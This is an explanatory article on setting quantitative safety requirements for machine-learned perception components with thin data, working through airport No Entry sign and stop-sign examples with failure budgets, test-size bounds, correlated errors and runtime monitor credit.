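# Setting safety requirements for machine-learned components when training data are thin

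## Why learned components need a different kind of safety requirement

A safety requirement states how a part of a system must behave, or how rarely it may fail, for the whole system to be acceptably safe. Engineers have written such requirements for decades, first for hardware and later for programmed software. A learned component consists of a model fitted to data and the processing around that model. An example is a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, together with the code that prepares the images and the code that turns the network's output into a braking signal. Safety requirements are harder to write for learned components, whose errors tend to cluster where the training data are sparse, which is also where their makers know least about them.

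Programmed software starts from a written specification. The engineer who programs an airbag can state the deceleration at which the bag must fire, and a colleague can check the code against that statement. Nobody can write such a specification for a pedestrian detector, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. Instead, developers collect images, have people draw boxes around the pedestrians, and train a network until its outputs match the boxes well. These labeled images serve as the specification. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) concludes that such a specification is always incomplete, because no one can collect every possible input. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, that an input lying between two training examples will get a response lying between theirs, but this is not guaranteed.

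Suppose a manufacturer trains a pedestrian detector on a million images, of which 200 show snow at night. What safety requirement should the detector meet on snowy nights, and how could anyone check that it does?

### Targets for hardware, assurance levels for software

A quantitative safety target is the highest acceptable probability of a dangerous failure, per hour, per flight or per demand (each time the component has to act). Aviation has the most explicit scheme. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades failures by their effects, and its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) pairs each grade with an average probability per flight hour.

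| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | about 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less |

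Engineers then divide the figure for the aircraft among its parts. This works for hardware because they can measure how often valves and circuits break, and can add a second valve where one is not reliable enough.

Software does not wear out. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that its faults are there from the first day, so a program is either correct or incorrect against its specification. They also give a practical reason for not quantifying software's reliability. If a system has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a ten-hour mission, a tester running one copy would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

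For complex systems that no one can test exhaustively, the FAA accepts a different kind of requirement, the assurance level, which grades how rigorous development must be. The more severe a failure would be, the more the developers must do to find and correct their mistakes. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, notes that aviation's software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities. An assurance level gives confidence in the development work, but no one can convert it into a failure rate.

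Neither scheme suits a learned component well. Rigour still helps, since careless labels and coding errors do damage. But a team can carry out every step correctly and still end up with a network that misses pedestrians in snow, with no faulty line of code to find. A numerical target is also awkward, because a trained network is a fixed function that always gives the same answer for the same image, and it seems odd to speak of the probability that a fixed function fails.

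The oddness goes away when one asks where the inputs come from. Butler and Finelli made the point about ordinary programs: the surroundings supply a varying stream of inputs, so errors turn up at random although the program contains no randomness. Pai writes the failure probability of a learned model as a sum over all possible inputs x:

Pr(failure) = Σ 1(x) · Pr(x)

Here Pr(x) is the probability that input x occurs, and 1(x) equals 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. The only randomness is in which input occurs. Pai expects aviation rules to require both an assurance level and a numerical target for a learned component, and says that current guidance does not explain how to derive a performance figure for the model from the target.

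### Conditions, frequencies and data

The operating domain is the set of stated conditions in which the component has to work. The standards call it the operational design domain, or ODD. For the pedestrian detector, it might be city streets, by day and night, in any weather except dense fog. Driving with it in dense fog would be out-of-scope use. The operational profile adds how often each condition occurs in real use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) credits that idea to Musa's 1993 work on software.

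The failure rate depends on the operational profile as much as on the network. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 50 in night-time snow and none in other conditions. In a city where one encounter in 1,000 happens in such snow, it misses one pedestrian in 50,000 overall. In a northern town where one encounter in 20 does, the same detector misses one in 1,000.

Test results also depend on the mix of inputs in the test set. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and one who picks the reverse measures 86%. With cats and dogs in the proportion in which they live in Germany, the figure is 90.7%. All three figures are calculated correctly, but only the last describes the accuracy a German customer would get.

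Data coverage is a separate property: how fully and densely a dataset represents the conditions in the operating domain. A dataset that matches the operational profile will tend to have poor coverage, because cameras on cars in ordinary traffic record little data on rare conditions. Even if the 200 snowy images are a fair share of the million, they are a small sample and may come from only a handful of nights. A picture of a pedestrian in a snowstorm can therefore be an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the data on which the model was trained, even though it is within the operating domain.

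That picture involves two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge or data, and more data could reduce it. For example, two hundred examples give only a rough idea of how the network will respond to someone in a pale coat beside a snowbank. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or noise in the inputs, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. If snow on the lens hides a pedestrian, another hundred thousand images taken through snowy lenses will not make the pedestrian visible, though a heated lens might. The National Academies offer a rough way to tell which kind dominates, which is to plot accuracy against the amount of training data. If the curve is still rising, more data will help.

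It also matters whether the training data or the test data are thin. Developers train the network on one set of images and measure its performance on a separate set. A shortage of snowy training images makes errors in snow more likely. The National Academies explain that statistical learning achieves a low overall error partly by sacrificing performance on rare cases to improve it on common ones. A shortage of snowy test images leaves the network's errors in snow unmeasured, but doesn't make them more likely.

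Training data can be scarce when test data are not, and the reverse. A network trained on few images of snow might still handle it well because of what snow has in common with rain and darkness, but its developers could not show this with only ten test images. Another network might handle snow badly, but developers with 50,000 test images would know how badly and could keep the car off snowy roads at night. More often, both kinds of data are scarce, since developers commonly split one set of recordings into a training part and a test part. The National Academies recommend that a separate team collect the test data, so that the two sets may have different gaps.

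### What a low average error leaves out

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) gives a general argument that good average performance is not enough for safety. It uses a definition from the engineering literature, in which safety means reducing both the risk of harmful events and the epistemic uncertainty about them. Risk here means expected cost, which one can calculate when one knows the probabilities of the outcomes. Uncertainty means not knowing those probabilities, or knowing them only in part.

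Standard training deals with risk. From the available models it selects the model h with the lowest average loss over m training examples:

(1/m) · Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss L measures the gap between the model's output for example xᵢ and the correct label yᵢ. As the number of examples m grows, the average loss over those examples approaches the expected loss in use, if the examples come from the same distribution as the inputs in use.

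Varshney's first objection is that the proviso may fail, and that developers may have no way to find out. Even if it holds, training examples can still be missing from large, improbable parts of the input space. The model's output there depends entirely on its inductive bias, the tendency of a type of model and a training method to fill gaps in a particular way. Mistakes in these regions barely change the average error. A detector that got all 200 snowy images wrong would have an average error only 0.02 percentage points higher than one that got them all right. Varshney adds that the mathematics concerns long-run averages, while a deployed system meets a finite number of cases, and that L measures the distance between output and label, not injury.

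Changes to training can partly address this problem. Developers can give rare or dangerous cases more weight, as the National Academies suggest, and the network will then fit the 200 images better, but weighting adds no information about the 201st. Some decision theorists think probabilities can represent every kind of uncertainty, including ignorance. Varshney mentions this view but keeps the distinction anyway. The disagreement makes little difference here, because anyone who assigns a probability of error to a region without data is relying on a prior assumption, and a safety engineer will want a separate argument for that assumption.

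*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) applies four strategies from general safety engineering to machine learning.

Inherently safe design removes the hazard, for example by not using hydrogen in an airship. The equivalent in machine learning is to use a model that people can interpret and only inputs that are causally related to the outcome, so that developers can find and remove quirks of the data. This is hard to do for image recognition, and Varshney and Alemzadeh knew of no self-driving car designed this way.

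Safety reserves are the margins engineers leave between the load they expect and the load a structure can bear. For learned models, Varshney and Alemzadeh propose a limit on how far a model may fall short of the best achievable one. The limit applies under the least favourable assumption about what is unknown, such as the true share of snowy nights. A graded requirement, one whose strictness varies, can also serve as a reserve if it is strictest where data coverage is poorest.

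Safe failure means that a system stays safe when it stops doing its job, as a circuit does when its fuse blows. A classifier can decline to answer and hand the case to a person. There is no time for that in a moving car, so the car needs a runtime monitor, which checks inputs, outputs or conditions during use and triggers a warning or a fallback. Varshney warns about using low confidence, the obvious trigger. Classifiers report low confidence near the boundary between two classes, but where there are no training data, the position of that boundary depends on inductive bias. A network can be confidently wrong about a snowy image, so some designs add out-of-distribution detection, which checks whether the input resembles the training data.

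Procedural safeguards are measures outside the machine, such as audits, operator training, posted warnings, and open data that outsiders can inspect. Auditors of a safety-critical system usually want a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### How many tests without a failure

If the requirement is a number, somebody has to show that the component meets it, and a short calculation gives the least amount of testing that could do so. Let p be the true failure rate per test, and let testers run n independent tests drawn from the operational profile. The probability that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now find the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

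(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. This is a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites Clopper and Pearson (1934) and Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) for bounds of this kind.

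Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, calculate that the exact minimum is 299 tests for a failure rate limit of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A limit of one in a million takes about three million tests. For 10⁻⁹, the figure for catastrophic failures in aviation, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates three billion failure-free runs. It proposes to reduce that number by proving mathematically that most inputs cannot cause a failure and sampling only the rest. This approach is mostly unavailable for learned components. According to the National Academies, existing proof methods cover only narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing.

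Three million is the minimum, and a single failure raises it to about 4.7 million. If the developers respond by retraining, they have a new network, and the count starts again.

A dataset can contain far fewer independent tests than frames. Patel and Jung tested detectors that find cars in lidar scans, which measure distance with laser pulses, on two public datasets called KITTI and nuScenes. Successive annotated frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show the same cars from nearly the same spot, so they are not independent tests. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames but 150 separate recordings, about half of what a 1% limit requires, and only 24 of those recordings are daytime scenes with rain.

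The same arithmetic applies to the pedestrian detector. Suppose it handles three million independent encounters without a miss, enough to support a miss rate of one in a million overall. If one encounter in 1,000 happens in night-time snow, about 3,000 of them were in snow, and the bound for snow alone is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. The overall target would allow a miss rate that high in snow, because it would contribute exactly one miss per million encounters overall. To support one in a million in snow itself, the testers would need three million snowy encounters, which would take three billion encounters in ordinary driving. They can collect these sooner by deliberately driving on snowy nights, as long as they weight the results back to the operational profile before quoting an overall rate.

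## An airport sign detector: from an aircraft safety target to a per-image requirement

Aircraft taxiing between the gate and the runway pass No Entry signs, which may guard a taxiway reserved for traffic in the other direction or a junction with a service road. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) assesses a system for crews who overlook these signs. A forward-facing camera feeds a neural network that looks for the signs, and a controller warns the crew or applies the brakes. Pai reworks the assessment for the warning alone and derives a performance figure for the network from the safety target for the aircraft.

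The learned component here consists of the network, the code that prepares the camera images, and the code that decides from a series of network outputs whether a sign is present.

### From the flight to the sign

The crew remain responsible for spotting signs and slowing down, so the system is only a backup. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore rated a faulty warning as a minor failure, for which the limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour. This rating depends on how the aircraft uses the network, and would change if the pilot stopped looking for signs. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of a similar detector, assigned the lowest assurance level to a version that only informs the pilot, a higher one to a version that can trigger braking, and one of the top two to a version that supports fully autonomous taxiing.

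Engineers divide the limit among the system's parts with a fault tree, a diagram that works back from the unwanted event to the failures that could cause it. When any one of several failures could cause the event, their probabilities roughly add up, and the sum has to stay within the limit. A faulty warning could come from the cockpit warning system, random hardware faults or a mistake by the learned component. By convention, only hardware failures get a probability in such a tree, but Pai also includes the network's mistakes, which have a long-run frequency too. The paper also corrects the 2024 tree, which treated a missing warning as a loss of the system, although a working system can fail to warn.

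For the four-hour flight in the example, the probability limit for the whole warning function is 4×10⁻³. The tree allocates a tenth of that, 4×10⁻⁴, to signs that the component misses. An aircraft passes two No Entry signs on an average flight, so the allowance per sign is 2×10⁻⁴, or one miss in 5,000 signs.

### From the sign to the image

The component processes several images of each sign. At 30 knots, the highest taxiing speed in the example, the aircraft covers about 15 metres a second. A pilot who takes 3 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 66 metres to stop. The system has to detect signs from up to 85 metres away, which leaves roughly 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. At about ten images a second, the network processes 12 images in that time.

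Pai's rule is that the component confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. Seven misses therefore leave the sign unconfirmed, and the crew get no warning. If the network misses the sign in any one image with probability p, and the 12 results are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance of seven or more misses:

Pr(sign unconfirmed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

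C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are missed. The rest of each term is the probability of missing exactly those i images.

With p = 0.1, the sum is about 5×10⁻⁵, or one sign in 20,000. It reaches the target of 2×10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 and treats 0.124 as the limit. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten would therefore meet the target, which allows the warning to fail at most once in 5,000 signs.

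The threshold of 6 is a choice. Confirming a sign after 5 detections would let the network miss up to about 17.7% of images, while requiring 7 would cut that to about 8.7%. A lower threshold makes the network easier to develop, but fewer mistaken detections can then trigger a false warning. Dmitriev and colleagues chose a threshold of 5 and a miss rate of 0.19, which they calculated with the Poisson distribution, an approximation for counts of rare events. The binomial formula gives a failure probability of about 4×10⁻⁴ for that pair, twice the target.

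Pai also limits the proportion of misses in a sequence of 12 to 0.187, the expected proportion plus one standard deviation, which is just over two misses. This limit is a poor pass mark for a single approach, because a network that exactly met the 0.1 requirement would still exceed it, with three or more misses, in about 11% of approaches. A higher share than that could still be a useful early warning.

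### How many test images

Nobody can observe the true miss rate, so testers have to estimate it from a sample. Pai requires a rate of at most 0.1 in the test and at most 0.124 in reality, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to find out how large the sample must be. The inequality limits the chance that an average over n independent samples lies further than ε from the true value:

Pr(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2 · e^(−2nε²)

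Pai accepts a chance of 0.001 and, as a safety margin, sets ε at 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. Solving for n gives at least 26,393 samples. Without the margin, ε would be 0.024 and about 6,600 samples would be enough, because n is inversely proportional to ε². The inequality is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution of errors. For a network with a miss rate near 0.1, the normal approximation would give about 6,800 samples with ε at 0.012.

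The 26,393 images have to be independent samples, and the 12 images from one approach are not independent of each other. So 44 minutes of video would not be enough, even though it contains that many images at ten a second. Testers who took one image per approach, to be safe, would need 26,393 approaches, or about 13,000 flights with two signs each.

### Twelve looks at the same sign

The binomial formula also assumes independence, and an error in that assumption has a much larger effect there. Suppose the network misses one image in ten, but its misses always come together, so that it sees a sign in either all 12 images or none. It still meets the per-image requirement of 0.1, but it misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target.

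The result can be even worse. A miss rate of 0.1 means an average of 1.2 misses per approach, and seven misses in one approach are enough to leave a sign unconfirmed. If every failed approach had exactly seven misses and every other approach had none, about 17% of signs would go unconfirmed.

Real detectors lie somewhere between independence and these extremes, depending on what causes the error. An unusual arrangement of pixels may fool a network in one image and be gone in the next. But EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and the company Daedalean point out that errors tend to persist where training data are scarce or the task is harder. The standard model in vehicle-tracking software treats detections at successive moments as independent, but *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) describes detections close together in time as "highly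 correlated". In the simulated driving experiments of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. A car could avoid a crash even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short.

Pai concedes that the 12 images are a correlated series and that the network's outputs are not independent, but keeps the independence assumption, arguing that it is used only to set the requirements, which meet the target by construction. Testers must then verify the component on realistic, correlated data without using the binomial model. Pai adds that random errors lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst, one that is always wrong. On this view, any component that meets or exceeds the requirements will also meet the target.

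This defence is only partly convincing. Meeting the requirements guarantees the target only within the model, and the network with bunched misses satisfies the per-image requirement but fails the target. However, Pai's list of requirements also includes the original one, a probability below 2×10⁻⁴ of missing a sign, and testing that requirement on whole approaches would expose the bunching. By the 3/n rule for failure-free tests, 95% confidence would take about 15,000 independent approaches with no unconfirmed signs.

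Developers can still use the per-image figure to reject a network, but not to accept one. If the images in an approach are equally difficult, and only shared conditions such as weather link their errors, a network with a miss rate above 0.124 is certain to fail to meet the target.

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, instead assume nothing about how errors are related. Their example is a car that brakes as soon as one sensor frame shows something too close. The car hits an obstacle only if it misses it in every frame, so the chance of a collision is at most the chance of a miss in the best frame, the one where a miss is least likely. If the road has fewer than one obstacle per 100 km and the best frame misses fewer than one obstacle in 1,000, the car will have fewer than one collision per 100,000 km.

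The same caution would make the sign detector's requirement more than 800 times as strict as Pai's. Since a lost sign takes at least seven misses, the share of lost signs cannot exceed 12p/7. To keep that share below 2×10⁻⁴ whatever the pattern of errors, p would have to be below about 0.00012, or one miss in some 8,600 images. Evidence about how errors cluster could justify a requirement between this figure and Pai's.

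### Snow in the average

Thin training data can produce this kind of clustering, even in a network with good average performance. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 2% of approaches take place in snow, which was rare in the training data, and the network misses half the images from those approaches. In all other conditions it misses 9%. Suppose also that errors are independent within each approach, which favors the binomial model.

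| Conditions | Share of approaches | Miss rate per image | Chance that a sign goes unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 2% | 0.50 | about 39% |
| All others | 98% | 0.09 | about 0.0025% |
| Overall | 100% | 0.098 | about 0.78% |

The average miss rate of 0.098 meets the requirement of 0.1, but the overall failure probability is about 0.0078, nearly 40 times the target. Snow accounts for more than 99% of that failure probability. In snow, the crew would get no warning for about two signs in five.

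Across all approaches, a miss in one image raises the chance of a miss in another image of the same approach only from 9.8% to about 13%. Someone checking for correlation might dismiss so slight a dependence, but it makes the failure probability about 170 times what the binomial formula gives for a miss rate of 9.8%.

Splitting the test results by weather would reveal the problem. A representative sample of 26,393 images would include about 530 in snow, enough to distinguish a miss rate of 50% from one of 10%. But testers can only split results by conditions that someone has recorded. If nobody had recorded the lighting, for example, they would not find a fault that appeared only under a certain type of floodlight.

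The developers would then have to decide how good the network must be in snow. If the target has to hold in snow itself, the per-image limit is still 0.124. If it only has to hold on average over all approaches, the network could miss nearly 23% of snowy images, because snow is rare and the other conditions use up little of the allowance. Choosing between these is a decision about safety policy, which the binomial formula cannot settle. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) describes a framework that divides the operating domain into situations, keeps a separate probabilistic guarantee for each, and combines them according to how often each situation is thought to occur.

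A shortage of test data can largely determine the result of such a calculation, even when the component performs well. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) studied how often a network that finds cars in lidar scans would miss a stopped car ahead for long enough to cause a crash. By their analysis, a crash requires at least 14 misses in at most 55 frames. They split the test frames into ordinary scenes and crowded ones, with more than ten objects within 40 metres.

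The network missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded frames, but 67 frames are weak evidence. Adding a margin for sampling error at 99% confidence raised the two rates to 6.7% and 11.0%. Under the binomial formula, the first rate gives a dangerous run of misses in about one encounter in 87,000, and the second in about one in 485. Crowded scenes made up at most 4.3% of the driving but contributed 89% of the estimated risk. Testing more frames of crowded scenes might lower that estimate without any change to the network, whereas in the snow example only a better network, or a rule against relying on it in snow, would help.

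Salay and colleagues also say where their independence assumption fails. It may hold for errors caused by rain or snow in the air, which change from frame to frame, but not for those caused by an unusual car or a surface that reflects lidar badly. Once the network has missed such a car, it is likely to keep missing it. A faded or partly covered No Entry sign at an airport could cause the same repeated misses.

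### Representative data and false alarms

Pai did not train or test a network. The paper assumes that somebody will define the operating domain well and collect training and test data that represent it, which is hard to do. The written data requirements for the 2023 sign classifier called for images in fair weather, rain, snow and fog, at four times of day and at three American airports. As worded, they did not say how many images each condition needed, so a few snow images would have satisfied them. Dmitriev and colleagues built a tool that counts the images linked to each requirement, which would at least reveal a shortage. Their images came from flight simulators, so even enough snow images would not show how the network handles real snow.

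Representative data also go out of date when the mix of conditions changes, as Pai acknowledges. In the invented example, a hard winter with snow on 10% of approaches would raise the average miss rate to about 0.13, above the limit.

The derivation also covers only approaches where a No Entry sign is present and assumes that nothing else in view could be mistaken for one, so the calculation leaves out false alarms. Pai says this makes the requirements too optimistic. In the fault tree, a false warning and a missing warning are two forms of the same failure, so any allowance for false alarms would have to come out of the budget that currently goes entirely to missed signs. False alarms also have far more opportunities to occur than missed signs. Ten minutes of taxiing contain about 500 periods of 1.2 seconds, nearly all without a No Entry sign, and in each of those, six mistaken detections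 could trigger a false warning.

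## A stop-sign recogniser: allowing for out-of-scope use, runtime warnings and wrong labels

Pai's requirement for the airport detector covers signs inside the operating domain. A component in service will sometimes meet inputs from outside that domain, and some of its test images will be wrongly labelled. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) quantify both problems in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, and count them against the safety target before deciding how many test failures to allow. They also count failures that the component flags during use in its favour. All four work at Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering.

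The example is a network that decides from a car's camera image whether there is a stop sign. The operating domain is public streets in Germany. The dangerous failure is a missed stop sign without a warning, because the car may then drive straight through the junction. A miss with a warning doesn't count, since the rest of the car can respond. The target probability of an unflagged miss is at most 0.002, or one in 500 images of stop signs, and the developers have to show this with 99.99% confidence.

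The 0.002 is only an illustration. In a real project, engineers would use a fault tree, as in the airport example, to derive the figure from a target for the whole safety function.

### Testing alone

Suppose first that the car never leaves the operating domain, the labels are perfect and the component gives no warnings. Testers then need only a representative sample of German stop-sign images. Kläs and colleagues calculate that the component passes if it misses fewer than 149 of 100,000 such images.

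A network with a true miss rate of exactly 0.002 would miss 200 of 100,000 images on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. It would miss fewer than 149 by luck only about once in 10,000 tests, which is what 99.99% confidence means here. The developers therefore need a measured rate just under 0.0015 to support a claim of 0.002. With a million images, a measured rate of about 0.0018 would be enough. As at the airport, the images have to be independent.

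The limits in the rest of the calculation apply to the upper confidence bound on the miss rate, which starts at 0.002, and not to the measured rate.

### Use outside the operating domain

A German car may cross into France. Germany may redesign its stop signs, and new kinds of buildings and road users may change what its streets look like. Let s be the probability of out-of-scope use and t the upper bound on the miss rate inside the domain. Kläs and colleagues then have:

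Pr(unflagged miss) ≤ t · (1 − s) + s

The last term is really s times 1, because they assume that the network misses every stop sign outside the domain. There are infinitely many possible inputs out there, and nobody can test a representative sample of them. With s at 0.0005, or one stop sign in 2,000, the limit on t becomes (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005), which is about 0.0015. (The paper's next equation contains a misprint that would put the failure probability close to 1, but its results follow from the formula above.)

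This approach assumes a failure rate of 100% where there are no data, which is the harshest way to make a requirement depend on data coverage. The assumption is probably too pessimistic for France, where stop signs are also red octagons with the word STOP. Developers could check by testing the network on French images, but that would extend the operating domain to France.

If s exceeds 0.002, even a network that never misses a German stop sign would fail the requirement. Kläs and colleagues treat s as a function that rises over time, and 0.0005 is its value at one chosen moment. By the time s reaches 0.001, the limit on t has fallen to about 0.001. A component that passed when it was new could therefore fail later, even if nobody changes the network, so the safety case is valid only for a limited time.

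The formula also shows that developers cannot remove a weakness just by shrinking the operating domain. Suppose the network misses 20% of stop signs on snowy nights, and one stop sign in 1,000 appears on such a night. If the domain includes snowy nights, they add 0.0002 to the failure probability. If the developers exclude them but cars still drive through the snow, s rises by 0.001, which is five times as much. The exclusion helps only if the car recognises and responds to more than 80% of these cases.

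Inside the domain, t is a single rate across all conditions, so the average can obscure results for a thinly covered condition, as it did for snow at the airport. Herd and colleagues think a single overall rate is rarely adequate for learned components.

### Credit for warnings

Some runtime monitors estimate the probability that the network's current output is wrong and alert the car's other systems when that probability is high. The car might then slow down, prompt the driver to take over, or switch to a simpler algorithm with a better safety record.

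To give such a monitor credit, testers measure what share of the misses it flags. A miss rate of about 0.002 in 100,000 images gives about 200 misses. In the example the monitor flags 85 of them, or 42.5%. Two hundred is a small sample, so Kläs and colleagues take the lower confidence bound at 99.99%, which is about 0.30. With d for this credit, the formula becomes:

Pr(unflagged miss) ≤ t · (1 − s − d) + s

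The limit on t rises to 0.0015 / 0.6995, or about 0.0021. The network may now miss slightly more than one sign in 500, because the monitor catches some of the misses. Strictly, the bracket should be (1 − s) · (1 − d), but the difference is negligible with these numbers.

However, the network in the example would not pass. Its 200 misses in 100,000 images give an upper confidence bound of about 0.0026, while a limit of 0.0021 allows only about 161 misses. Kläs and colleagues use the 200 misses only to show how to measure the monitor, and the same numbers would not support a successful safety case if copied.

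A better network also provides less evidence about its monitor, because it has fewer misses for the monitor to flag. If the network had only 20 misses and the monitor flagged 8 of them, the share flagged would be almost the same, but the credit at 99.99% confidence would drop to about 0.08. A network that good would hardly need the credit, but the lack of evidence is a bigger problem for developers whose target is so strict that they need both a very good network and a well-tested monitor.

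The formula does not penalise false warnings. A monitor that flagged every image would catch every miss, so a network of any quality would satisfy the formula. A usable requirement therefore needs a separate limit on false warnings, and how strict it should be depends on what the car does when it receives a warning.

*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from the institute, compares possible responses. In its example, a car follows another and uses a learned estimate of the road's grip under the car in front. More grip lets the leader stop sooner, so an estimate that is too low is dangerous. When the uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold, the follower assumes the most grip the leader could have and drops back. A false warning therefore only adds some distance between the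 cars. If several uncertain quantities share one allowance, each gets a stricter threshold and the car falls back on worst-case values more often. Groß and colleagues suggest combining the uncertainties first and applying a single threshold to the result. A stop-sign recogniser has no similarly harmless fallback, because a car that treated every doubtful image as a stop sign would brake in the middle of traffic.

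Evidence about a monitor is harder to collect on the road than on labelled images. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. After an intervention, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so analysts have to reconstruct it, for example in simulation. Many logs also record that the monitor was wrong without recording whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger, a distinction on which the credit d depends. Salako and Muhammad find that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

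### Why a GPS check earns credit and a learned detector does not

The car can also check whether it is still inside its operating domain. Kläs and colleagues suppose that half of all out-of-scope use happens because the car is outside Germany, and that a GPS check catches 99% of those cases. The check would therefore catch 49.5% of all out-of-scope use, so the allowance for it falls from 0.0005 to about 0.00025 and the limit on t rises to about 0.0025. The network with 200 misses would still narrowly fail, since this limit allows about 192.

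A GPS check cannot detect a redesigned sign on a German street, but an out-of-distribution detector might, because it reacts to unfamiliar inputs whatever the cause. Kläs and colleagues recommend using these detectors as a last line of defence but think it questionable to count any benefit from them in the calculation.

To count an out-of-scope detector towards a safety requirement, developers need to know its detection rate, which they can only estimate from a representative sample of out-of-scope inputs. They have plenty of in-scope examples, so they can measure how often the detector raises a false alarm, but they have no such sample of out-of-scope inputs. They can collect some unfamiliar images and find that detector A catches more of them than detector B, but the result depends on which images they chose and doesn't give a detection rate for the unfamiliar inputs that cars will meet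 on the road.

This objection does not apply to GPS because "outside Germany" is one specific way of leaving the domain. Fleet records show how often cars cross the border, and engineers can estimate how often a GPS receiver would fail to detect this. Similarly, developers could test a learned detector on a representative sample of French street scenes and credit it with the share it flagged. They still could not credit it for detecting changes that nobody had thought of, which are the main reason for having it.

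It is somewhat inconsistent to rely on experts for the total probability of out-of-scope use but refuse to put a number on its detection. If nobody can sample out-of-scope conditions, it is hard to see how anyone knows that cars will be out of scope at one stop sign in 2,000, or that half of those cases will be abroad. The best defence is that experts can base the first estimate on decades of watching traffic and road signs change, whereas estimating detection means predicting how a network will respond to inputs that were absent from its training data and that its makers have never seen. The experts' number is therefore less of a guess than a detection figure would be, but it is still a guess.

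*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) makes much the same objection to these detectors, that developers evaluate them empirically and cannot be sure of any specified accuracy. It adds that a self-driving car on a highway can't pause its perception while the images look unfamiliar. Cheng (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, argues that designing detectors to score well on standard metrics is not enough to support safety claims, and that a component that checks another needs even more rigorous engineering.

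Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not replace the warnings credited earlier. In the experiments in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), a simulated detector rejected every out-of-distribution image and accepted all others. In most cases it still let through more than 7% of the network's errors, because networks also make mistakes on familiar inputs.

Giving a learned detector no credit makes little difference in the stop-sign example. If the detector were credited with catching 90% of the out-of-scope use that remained after the GPS check, the limit on t would rise only from 0.0025 to about 0.0028. But if s were 0.005, about 0.0025 would remain after the GPS check, which alone exceeds the target. The developers could then meet the target only by crediting the learned detector, so they would have a strong motive to believe an optimistic detection rate.

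### Wrong labels

If a sign is half hidden by a branch, both the person labelling the image and the network may miss it. The label then matches the network's output, so testers count no failure. They also miss the failure if they test only images labelled as stop signs, because this image is left out. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, that every wrong label hides a dangerous miss. They argue that images that are hard for people to label are often hard for the network too, so it would be unsafe to assume that the network does as well on them as on other images.

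The true miss rate is then at most the rate measured against the labels plus the rate of labelling errors. For a labelling error rate of 0.001, Kläs and colleagues subtract 0.001 from every limit on t. The rates in the table and the counts 149 and 64 are theirs, and the other counts follow from the same binomial calculation.

| Included in the calculation | Limit on t | Misses allowed in 100,000 images | Limit on t with label errors | Misses allowed with label errors |
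|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.0020 | 149 | 0.0010 | 64 |
| Out-of-scope use | 0.0015 | about 106 | 0.0005 | about 25 |
| Also runtime warnings | 0.0021 | about 161 | 0.0011 | about 76 |
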